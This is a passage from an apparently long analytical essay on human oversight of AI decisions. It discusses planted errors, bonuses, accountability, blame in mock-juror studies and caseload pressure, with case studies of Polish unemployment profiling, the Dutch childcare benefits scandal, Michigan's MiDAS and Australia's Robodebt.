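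Planting errors in live decisions about people is harder to justify than projecting a fake gun into the X-ray image of a suitcase. A screener who misses the fake gun harms nobody, but if the benefits officer confirms a planted flag on a real claim, an innocent person's payment stops unless the agency intercepts the decision. Using old cases avoids this, but a proper check includes phone calls, and a call about a claim settled last year would alarm the claimant or reveal the test. Planted cases can therefore test how well she reads records but little of her other checking. They also take up her time while real claimants wait.

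The fakes can also mislead screeners. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. Staff may also object to the testing. Bassetti (2017), in *Airport security contradictions*, describes how a change to threat image projection at an Italian airport had unintended effects, and how such effects can escalate workers' resistance.

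Planted errors can give an agency some evidence of what a reasonable check would have caught, which helps it judge whether an officer is to blame for missing an AI error. Riz à Porta and colleagues measured the difficulty of each fake by how often screeners at the airport missed it, and an agency could do the same with planted AI errors. If nearly every officer catches a certain kind of error, missing it suggests carelessness, but if nearly everyone misses it, there is little reason to blame any one officer.

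### Bonuses for independent judgement

An employer could instead pay people for working out the answer themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem as Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, in which a person who wants to avoid work may accept the answer of an AI that is less accurate than she is. A bonus for correct independent answers can correct this. The bonus should equal the cost of her effort divided by her chance of being right, so it would be 1.25 if the effort costs her 1 and she is right 80 per cent of the time.

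One experiment tested two bonuses on 180 people recruited online, with 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs and could see the AI's answer and its confidence. The static bonus applied to every image. The dynamic bonus was larger but applied only where the AI's confidence was low and human judgement was therefore likely to help most. Maximum earnings were the same in all three groups.

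| Group | Pay per correct answer | Bonus for solving it alone | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | None | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Static bonus | 3p | 3p, any image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Dynamic bonus | 3p | 6p, low AI confidence only | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer by well over one standard deviation, but that doesn't necessarily mean people judged the answers better. In the static group, people chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer anyway 45 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent in the baseline group and 32 per cent in the dynamic group. Some of them may have agreed with the AI, but several wrote that they did it for the bonus. A bonus for catching planted errors can't be gamed this way, because repeating the AI's answer never earns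 it.

The evidence that the dynamic bonus improved accuracy is weak. Holstein and colleagues report a significant improvement, but it is one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, an effect of that size would normally give a *t*-statistic of about 0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance. They report 5.0, from a test that weights participants by the precision of their results. The most encouraging result is for images on which people usually outperform the AI, where accuracy rose from 50 to 57 per cent (0.25 standard deviations), but even that would be uncertain in groups this small.

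Participants offered the dynamic bonus also reported a higher mental workload than the baseline group and completed about two fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by completions gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, against 16.3 without a bonus. Whether the bonus is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a late one, and in a benefits office either can cost someone a month's rent.

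Targeting by confidence also gives overseers no reward for catching errors the AI makes with high confidence, because it directs their effort to cases the AI marks as doubtful.

### Making oversight work worth doing

Professional pride motivates people to check even when errors are rare, so an employer might try to design a job that people take pride in. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports four workshops with 12 people who had experience grading in psychology or computer science. Each group had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student answers, then discussed the experience and built paper models of a better interface.

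Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. They preferred to look for particular problems, such as students whom the AI had wrongly failed. One participant who looked for these students had a better experience than the others, while another, who looked for answers with too many points, felt bad about taking marks away. Overseers who look for the errors that feel meaningful to correct may therefore neglect other kinds. For example, benefits officers who enjoy saving claimants from wrongful suspension might be less keen to look for fraud the system has missed.

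The paper relates these reactions to SMART, a model from work psychology that describes five characteristics of good work:

- Stimulating work offers variety and problems that call on a person's skills. An interface could bring unusual or borderline cases to the overseer's attention.
- Mastery means that people understand their task and learn how well they are doing. Participants wanted to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and what their own interventions had changed.
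- Autonomous work leaves people some choice of method and timing, such as which cases to examine.
- Relational work connects people with colleagues and with those they affect. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd student answers.
- Tolerable work avoids excessive or conflicting demands. Some participants removed the "accept" button for individual tests, because it drew them back into grading everything.

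These aims can conflict. More freedom to correct grades also made participants less sure whether they were overseers or graders. Some wanted to treat the AI as a colleague, which might make the work more pleasant but could also increase over-reliance.

Planted errors could help the officer gain mastery by giving her regular feedback she otherwise lacks, as long as she doesn't experience them mainly as surveillance. The workshops can't show whether any of this would improve detection, because they recorded what a few people wanted after a short exercise and didn't measure how many errors a redesigned job would help them catch.

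Responsibility also affected how the participants felt about the work. One group linked its frustration to a sense that a human must answer for each grade. A participant in another group felt less lonely and more secure because the AI seemed to share responsibility for the result.

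## What holding overseers accountable does to their judgement

An employer that cannot afford to reward careful checking can instead threaten to punish careless checking, for example with a fine, a disciplinary meeting or a lawsuit. Such threats can make people check more, but can also make them afraid to disagree with the AI.

### Fines in the effort model

In the model of Yin and colleagues, a fine for each missed error motivates the benefits officer as much as an equal reward for each correct output. With the same cost and detection functions as before, her best effort under a fine of *L* is *pL*. The illustrative figures below are calculated from that formula and do not come from their paper.

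| AI error rate | Fine needed for an effort of 0.5 | Expected fine per case | Average number of cases per fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.25 | 2,000 |

As the AI improves, the fines become rarer and larger, but their average cost to her stays the same. If full effort, which costs 0.5, stands for the half-hour check, a fine of 500 equals 500 hours of her work, or about three months. Luck also matters more. Over 2,000 cases with the most accurate system, an officer who keeps her effort level at 0.5 has a 37 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 26 per cent chance of paying at least twice, so the total fines of two equally careful officers could easily differ by 1,000.

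The agency can also fine her only for errors it discovers, so if it discovers one missed error in ten, the fine has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. An employee can lose only so much. If the harshest penalty is dismissal, and that is as bad for her as a fine of 50, her effort drops to 0.05 when the AI errs once in a thousand cases. Fining her for errors she could not have seen, such as the mistaken bank match, does not increase her effort.

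### Experiments with accountable overseers

Psychologists usually study a milder form of accountability, in which people expect to have to explain themselves to someone. Much of the work on automation bias comes from simulated flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events, but it failed to announce six events in 100. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew the instruments were always right. The aid still improved their overall performance, from about 84 to 89 correct responses in 100.

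In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that accountability reduced errors from automation bias when people had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An agency that holds its officers accountable for closing cases shouldn't expect the same benefit.

The result did not fully carry over to professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots already answer for their flying, so an experimenter's request may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did check more and make fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. This correlation comes from an analysis done afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check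 more. Still, it fits the idea that professional pride sustains checking where outside incentives fail.

There seems to be no direct replication with a current AI system, and the nearest studies give mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. Both aids were far less reliable than the systems that produce incentive collapse. *Check the box!* is closer to the benefits office case, because participants selected job applicants with an AI-based dashboard. Reminding them that they were responsible for the decision did not make them verify more, but warning them about system errors did. However, a reminder is a weak form of accountability,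 since nobody was going to question the participants.

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a decision, and outcome accountability means answering for how it turned out. Under process accountability, a supervisor would ask the benefits officer which records she read and whom she phoned. Under outcome accountability, he would ask only whether the suspension proved right.

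Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concludes that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People must know before they form a view that they will have to explain it, because those who find out after committing themselves tend to defend what they did. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about the process than the outcome. They should not know what the audience believes, because people who know tend to adopt that view. By this standard, the officer whose manager bought the fraud system and often praises it is in a bad position, because she can guess which answer he would like.

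The effort model gives another reason to prefer process accountability. A fine for missed errors can apply only when the AI makes a mistake, which is rare, but a supervisor can look for signs of checking in any file. If he reviews 5 per cent of files and docks the officer 10 for each one she did not check, and proportionately less for a partial check, her best effort is 0.5 at any AI error rate. Planting errors also keeps her effort from depending on how often the AI errs, but it requires fake claims. However, the supervisor sees only what she wrote in the file, so she may learn to document more checking than she does.

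There is also a case for outcome accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point to blind spots in the experimental research that favours process accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability made people better at sharing knowledge, and combining both kinds produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone. But forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, while the benefits officer rarely does, so she has little chance to learn from outcomes and her agency has few to judge her by.

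### When agreeing with the AI is safer

Blame affects how an overseer acts on her doubts as well as how carefully she checks. Suppose the officer has checked a flag and thinks it 60 per cent likely to be wrong. If wrongly clearing a claim is as harmful as wrongly suspending it, she should clear the flag. But if she expects twice as much blame for a mistake made against the AI's advice as for one made by following it, her expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for confirming and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for clearing, so she confirms. She would clear the flag only if she were more than two-thirds sure it was wrong. Holding her more accountable in this way might make her check more carefully without changing her decision.

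Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looks for this effect among bail judges in Kentucky. Court officers there could already tell judges by phone whether a simple scoring tool rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law left the tool unchanged but added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. If recommendations only convey information, judges who already knew the rating had no reason to change their decisions. But if judges also fear a backlash when someone they released commits a crime, the recommendation shields them from some of the blame, and they should become more lenient.

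Judges' lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50 per cent relative to high-risk cases, which received no recommendation. Part of this rise could be due to the information in the rating, because the law also obliged judges to consider it, and Albright estimates that they had previously done so in only about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for that, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. The share of lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, for whom the rating gave judges almost no new information.

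This is good evidence that recommendations change decisions, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. Judges may have followed the recommendations out of respect for the legislature's wishes, or because they were the default. Albright is more cautious in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website than in the April 2025 paper, referring to recommendations changing the cost of certain decisions but not to liability. A recommendation written into law probably also protects judges from blame better than a score from a software company would.

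Judges do not always defer to algorithmic recommendations. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in a state where judges routinely ignored a tool for predicting reoffending. Some did not know that their courts were supposed to use it. If nobody notices a recommendation, following it offers a judge little protection from blame, and disagreeing with it carries little risk.

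### How mock jurors judge doctors

Experiments with mock jurors test more directly whether people who disagree with an AI face more blame. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability. The analysis covers 1,356 people who passed the comprehension checks.

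In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

| Sample | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
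|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the original experiment, the AI's agreement added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose added only 0.68. A doctor whose AI recommended the standard dose was therefore much safer accepting it. If the AI recommended the unusual dose, she had to go against either the AI or normal practice, and rejecting its advice did not protect her.

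The American replication found the same pattern, but the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much. Some of the German differences are small enough to be due to chance. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly reliable, but its size does not.

These experiments have no version without an AI, so they can't show whether agreement protects the doctor or disagreement exposes her. A study led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University does include one, as Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, reports. More than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In the case of a brain bleed, the proportion who sided with the patient was:

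- just over 56 per cent when the case did not mention AI;
- 50 per cent when the AI had missed the bleed too;
- nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it.

The AI's disagreement therefore hurt the radiologist more than its agreement helped. Bernstein attributes this "AI penalty" partly to people's belief that AI is always right. Telling participants about the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong, only a third sided with the patient.

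Some of the penalty is reasonable, however. If the AI finds a bleed, the bleed was detectable, and the warning gives the radiologist a reason to look again. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had better epistemic access than a radiologist working without AI, so it is fairer to blame her for the miss. The warning is much weaker evidence of a bleed if the system raises many false alarms.

All these experiments also begin with an injured patient. A doctor who rightly overrules the AI usually prevents the injury, so no jury hears about it. Jurors see the overrides that went wrong, and a doctor who thinks about lawsuits may give too much weight to those cases. The participants also decided after reading a short description, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors.

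The effect may not extend to other professions. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, ran two survey experiments about judges and found that participants did not generally blame them more for departing from an algorithm, or less for following one. Part of the difference may be that these participants assigned blame to a public official, whereas the mock jurors in the medical studies applied a legal standard of reasonable care.

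Overseers may act on the blame they expect, even if they are wrong about it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists worried about their legal position if they went against an AI's recommendation. One also thought a doctor who trusted the AI would still be at fault if the patient died. Someone who expects blame either way may prefer not to use the system at all.

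### Who has to give reasons

Organisations often require overseers to justify overriding an AI. The resulting record helps them find faults in the AI and judge whether the overseer acted sensibly. There is also reason to be suspicious of overrides, since Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But requiring justification only for overrides makes it easier to agree with the AI and discourages good overrides as well as bad ones.

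How much this matters depends on what follows the written reason. Suppose an officer values a correct decision at 50 and her system errs in 1 per cent of cases, so that her optimal effort is 0.5. If she has to spend a quarter of an hour explaining each override, which she counts as a loss of 0.25, her effort hardly changes, because she rarely finds an error to explain. If each override also leads to an interview with her manager, which she counts as a loss of 10, her effort falls to about 0.4. An officer who cares very little about accuracy might confirm a flag she knows to be wrong to avoid writing the note. In Kentucky, a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words such as "flight risk" to the court officer, so the work of giving reasons probably doesn't explain much of the change Albright found.

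Requiring the officer to give reasons when she agrees as well removes this bias, because she then has to write something whatever she decides. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, supports such a rule for doctors, who should be able to give reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation beyond the fact that the system produced it, and should record those reasons. The review takes this advice from an opinion article by Sokol, who also reports that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

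A record of independent judgement may also protect the overseer. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a mock-jury experiment in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 per cent of participants found the radiologist at fault if he or she had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, but only 53 per cent did so if the radiologist had first read it alone and then again with the AI. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for the process. A second reading takes time, though, and in this case it did not prevent the injury.

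Time is also the main objection to requiring reasons for every decision. At 15 minutes each, sixty flags would take the officer 15 hours to write up, and she would probably start pasting in the same sentence. The agency could instead require reasons for a random tenth of the flags she confirmed and a random tenth of those she cleared, which would take her an hour and a half. She should know about the rule in advance, so that she expects to explain herself, but learn which cases were selected only after deciding them. Otherwise she could check only those cases carefully. She might still invent reasons afterwards, so the agency would need to compare them with a log of the records she opened.

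## Caseload pressure and routine approval in public agencies

An officer who has to decide 300 cases flagged by an AI system in a 7.5-hour day has 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, she can check 15 cases a day, and only by confirming the other 285 unread. If one flag in twenty is wrong, the day's cases include 15 errors, and she will catch fewer than one of them on average. Bonuses and fines can't change this, because she doesn't have enough time. Checking every flag would take 20 officers, which would defeat the purpose of a system bought to save staff time.

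Predictable errors would help her less here than they did in the effort model. Even if all the errors fell in a recognisable tenth of the caseload, she could check only half of those 30 cases, and seven or eight errors would still get through.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this officer has causal power and may have good intentions, but she lacks epistemic access to most of her cases because she has no time to study them. She can finish her work only through routine approval, which means confirming outputs without examining them. Blaming her for a particular missed error would be unfair unless the error was visible at a glance.

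Four well-documented failures in public agencies show how this happens in practice, though caseload does not fully explain any of them. In Poland, counsellors interviewed every client but almost never changed the computer's answer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and most of Michigan's MiDAS cases, the agency had removed human review, so there were no reviewers for caseload pressure to affect. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the remaining Michigan cases, staff looked at files, but the rules could produce a bad result even when staff followed them carefully. Only the Dutch system used machine learning. The others applied fixed rules, but a clerk deciding whether to trust a score faces much the same task either way.

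### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes the method. The software added up points for the answers to 24 questions, and every woman automatically received one point. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. A total above 59 put them in the third, which in practice shut them out of most programmes. This may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year, and they had no right of appeal.

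According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), the tool was supposed to be advisory, with the counsellor making the final decision. The counsellor interviewed each person, entered answers to the 16 questions that the software could not answer from existing records, and could then change the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, or about one in 170. Nearly half of counsellors (49.3 per cent) had used the option at least once, so many of them knew it existed.

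Counsellors had little time to use it. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. The reform had given job centres this extra work without relieving their existing staff shortages.

Changing a profile also took more effort than accepting it. The counsellor had to type a justification, while the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska consider this one reason counsellors so rarely disagreed. Like the benefits officer, counsellors had to give reasons only when they disagreed, which made agreement the easier choice, and they also worked under a time limit.

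Financial incentives did nothing to correct this. Job centres that placed more people in work received extra money, which they could share among staff as bonuses. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, writes that poorly paid staff often regarded the bonus as an extra month's salary, and that it led them to focus on clients who were easy to place. A counsellor who spent ten minutes moving someone out of the third profile would probably have taken on a harder client, leaving less time for the easier ones.

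In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 Polish job centres, 44.6 per cent said that profiling did not help them direct support better. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in June 2018 that some of the profiling provisions were unconstitutional, and parliament abolished the scheme with effect from June 2019. Neither decision seems to have targeted individual counsellors. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) also looks beyond the individual, grouping the influences on counsellors' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

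### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From April 2013 to July 2020, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to select childcare benefit applications for inspection. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the model gave people on low incomes higher risk scores, while people on high incomes escaped inspection. The model also treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Caseworkers manually reviewed the people it flagged.

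The information available at that step was poor in at least two ways. The tax authority kept a list of suspected fraudsters and used data from it to train and test its risk models until 2019. People stayed on the list for nearly five years on average, so an old, mistaken suspicion could help generate a new flag, which a caseworker might take for independent evidence. The authority also made it hard for parents, the people best able to correct a mistake, to do so. They had to supply more evidence of their entitlement, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that officials consistently refused to tell them what was wrong or missing.

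More time per file would have helped only up to a point, because the law itself was harsh. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry, concludes that flawed legislation had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. Parents were responsible for the accuracy of complicated information, and a small error could lead to a very large repayment. Even if a diligent caseworker spent an hour on a file and found only an honest mistake, the result could still be a ruinous demand.

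Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Some families fell into serious debt, couples divorced, and some parents lost custody of their children. These totals are weak evidence of routine approval because they do not measure how long caseworkers spent on a file or how often they rejected the model's fraud flags.

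Compensation figures are also a poor measure of error. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (June 2026) relayed a report by the newspaper NRC, based on seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 recipients had not really been victims. According to NRC, the finance ministry had paid each of them €30,000 or more despite warnings from officials. This doesn't lessen the harm to the actual victims, but dividing the number of people compensated by the number inspected would overstate how often the inspectors were wrong.

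The clearest consequences were political and institutional. Dutch News reported in *Tax officials face criminal investigation over child benefit scandal* (2020) that the finance ministry had asked prosecutors to look into possible discrimination and extortion by civil servants. The government resigned in January 2021, and that December the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of dual nationality data. The parliamentary inquiry also blamed the legislature and warned that it was still failing to repair the law.

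### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency ran its fraud system, MiDAS, both with and without human involvement, which makes it the most informative of the four cases. From October 2013 to August 2015, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software searched claimants' records for discrepancies, decided automatically whether the claimants had committed fraud, and started to collect the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. It found claimants to have committed fraud if they did not return a questionnaire or if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to a 2023 appeal ruling published by FindLaw.

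The agency referred some of these cases to staff and let the computer decide the rest. It later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* gives the results:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

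The often-quoted 93 per cent error rate comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had reversed 20,965 of the first 22,427 findings it re-examined (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017).

The table shows that a great many unsupported findings remained in place even when humans were involved. It does not establish that investigators halved the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random, and theirs may have been stronger to begin with. The review also covered only findings of fraud, so if investigators cleared thousands of other people whom the computer had flagged, those correct overrides do not appear in the table.

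The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement by the reason for reversal. The last column of the table below is an interpretation and does not come from the agency.

| Reason for reversal | Share | Could a longer check have caught it at the time? |
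|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | Only if the investigator questioned the agency's method |
| Contact with the claimant produced new information | 15% | Quite possibly |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | No, unless the investigator had waited for it |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | Probably |
| The appeals body sent the case back | 0.5% | Unclear |

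On this reading, haste or carelessness by investigators might account for about a fifth of the reversals. Most of the rest came from a method that the agency used and the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Even with a whole day for each file, an investigator who applied that method faithfully would have reached the same wrong answer. A reversal also did not always mean that the accused person was innocent. In the averaging cases, the agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers were often reluctant to do.

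Workload was also a problem, because the state had laid off many of the agency's staff and replaced them with the computer. Old cases took up a third of the agency's workload in September 2014, according to a contractor's report cited by GovTech. The agency was under little financial pressure to slow down, since its penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

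The accusations affected about 40,000 people. In August 2015 the agency stopped making fraud decisions automatically and left them to trained staff. In January 2017 the state moved the agency's director to "special projects", the Associated Press (2017) reported. The agency later said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and claimants obtained a separate $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan STPP (2024). Five claimants also sued two contractors and five individuals, including the former director, for violating their right to due process.

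### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt made a similar averaging error on a larger scale. Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated any gap between that average and the reported amounts as a sign of overpayment. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have concealed that amount in each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing.

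Human involvement in the scheme varied. It began in 2015 with a manual version, moved online in 2016 and later gave staff a larger role, according to BTW Media. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains that the automated system raised a debt whenever it found such a discrepancy. The Royal Commission into the scheme described the automation as "extremely rigid" and unable to depart from set actions, in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

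Staff who noticed a problem could not always stop it. A welfare rights service told a parliamentary inquiry about a client with a brain injury whose debt recovery the agency was supposed to pause during a review. Staff had noted this on her record. The inquiry report, reproduced by barnoldlaw (2022), gives her case as an example of employees being unable to override automated processes. A smaller caseload would not have given those employees the causal power they lacked.

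The Royal Commission traced Robodebt to the scheme's design and the people who approved it, so it would be wrong to describe it as a failure of individual reviewers. The department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that the proposal two departments prepared for Cabinet was misleading and did not disclose how they intended to use averaging. The scheme continued until November 2019 despite several inquiries and tribunal decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

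About 526,000 people received debt notices. Some borrowed money or drew on their pension savings to pay, and the Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving notices. In its response, the Australian Government promised to put humans "back at the centre" of services. This would address the lack of human review, but a person told to apply the same averaging rule would have raised the same debts.

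### Reading an override rate

Polish counsellors accepted 99.4 per cent of the computer's profiles. As with the approval figures for Claude Code, that number alone does not prove routine approval, because the override rate depends on the system's accuracy as well as on the reviewers' care:

override rate = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

As before, *p* is the system's error rate and *q* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch. The new term, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Even if *f* is zero, so that every override is right, the Polish rate of 0.58 per cent is compatible with very different levels of care:

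| If this share of profiles was wrong | Counsellors caught this share of the errors |
|---|---|
| 0.58% | All |
| 5% | 12% |
| 20% | 3% |

Accuracy probably doesn't explain the approval rate in Poland. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the algorithm relied on unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model, and used a formula that its designers had fitted to their assumptions instead of their results. These flaws don't show how many profiles were wrong, but it would be surprising if only about one in 170 were. More directly, *Time to Question if We Should* (Delobelle, Scott and colleagues) reports that counsellors accepted profiles even when they knew them to be wrong.

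But the figure misses any judgement counsellors used before the computer produced its answer. The questionnaire offered 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, and homelessness was not among them. For a homeless client, one counsellor would tick "too much competition". Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile regardless of the scoring. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many clerks treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, but others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the client wanted. A counsellor who chose the answers to get a particular profile had no need to override it afterwards. So the Polish evidence supports the claim that review of the computer's output was weak, but not that people had no influence on the result.

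Agencies could collect better evidence than this. Review times are the easiest to obtain, since the software usually records them. Short times are the most informative. An officer who confirms a flag in ten seconds cannot have phoned anyone, but one who leaves a file open for half an hour may just have been away from her desk. A log of the records she opened adds useful detail. If she never opened an easily accessible document that disproved the flag, she did not check properly, though the log can't show whether she understood the documents she did open.

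Results on known errors, whether planted by an agency or accidental, come closest to measuring *q* itself. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined accidental errors at a child-welfare hotline, where a tool sometimes displayed a different score from the one it should have given. Call workers were very good at identifying cases whose displayed score was too low, and were more likely to refer them for investigation. Social workers then visited the families. Among referred cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they accepted for services more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The call workers were evidently responding to real signs of risk and not just to the displayed score.

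Agencies can also re-examine a random sample of the decisions that reviewers confirmed. Michigan re-examined all its unappealed fraud findings. If a Polish audit had found that 5 per cent of accepted profiles were wrong, and every override was correct, counsellors would have caught 0.58 errors in every 100 profiles and missed about 4.97, which means they caught roughly one error in ten. The auditors should not know what the first reviewer decided. They also need a sound method, because an audit that averaged wages over a quarter would have approved most of Michigan's mistakes.

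The agency can't use any of these measures to tell a lack of time from a lack of will unless it also records caseload. It could then compare the same officers on busy and quiet days, with cases of similar difficulty. If they catch a much larger share of errors when they have 15 flags than when they have 300, the agency should reduce the caseload before it considers discipline. An officer who has half an hour for each flag and still confirms each one in ten seconds is much harder to excuse.

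## How blame falls on the nearest human: the moral crumple zone

The scandals over Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits and Polish profiling mostly led to criticism of ministers, managers and laws, not of the staff who handled the files. After accidents with automated machinery, however, blame often goes first to the person at the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), argues that this happens because automation has spread control among many people, while people still think of responsibility as individual.

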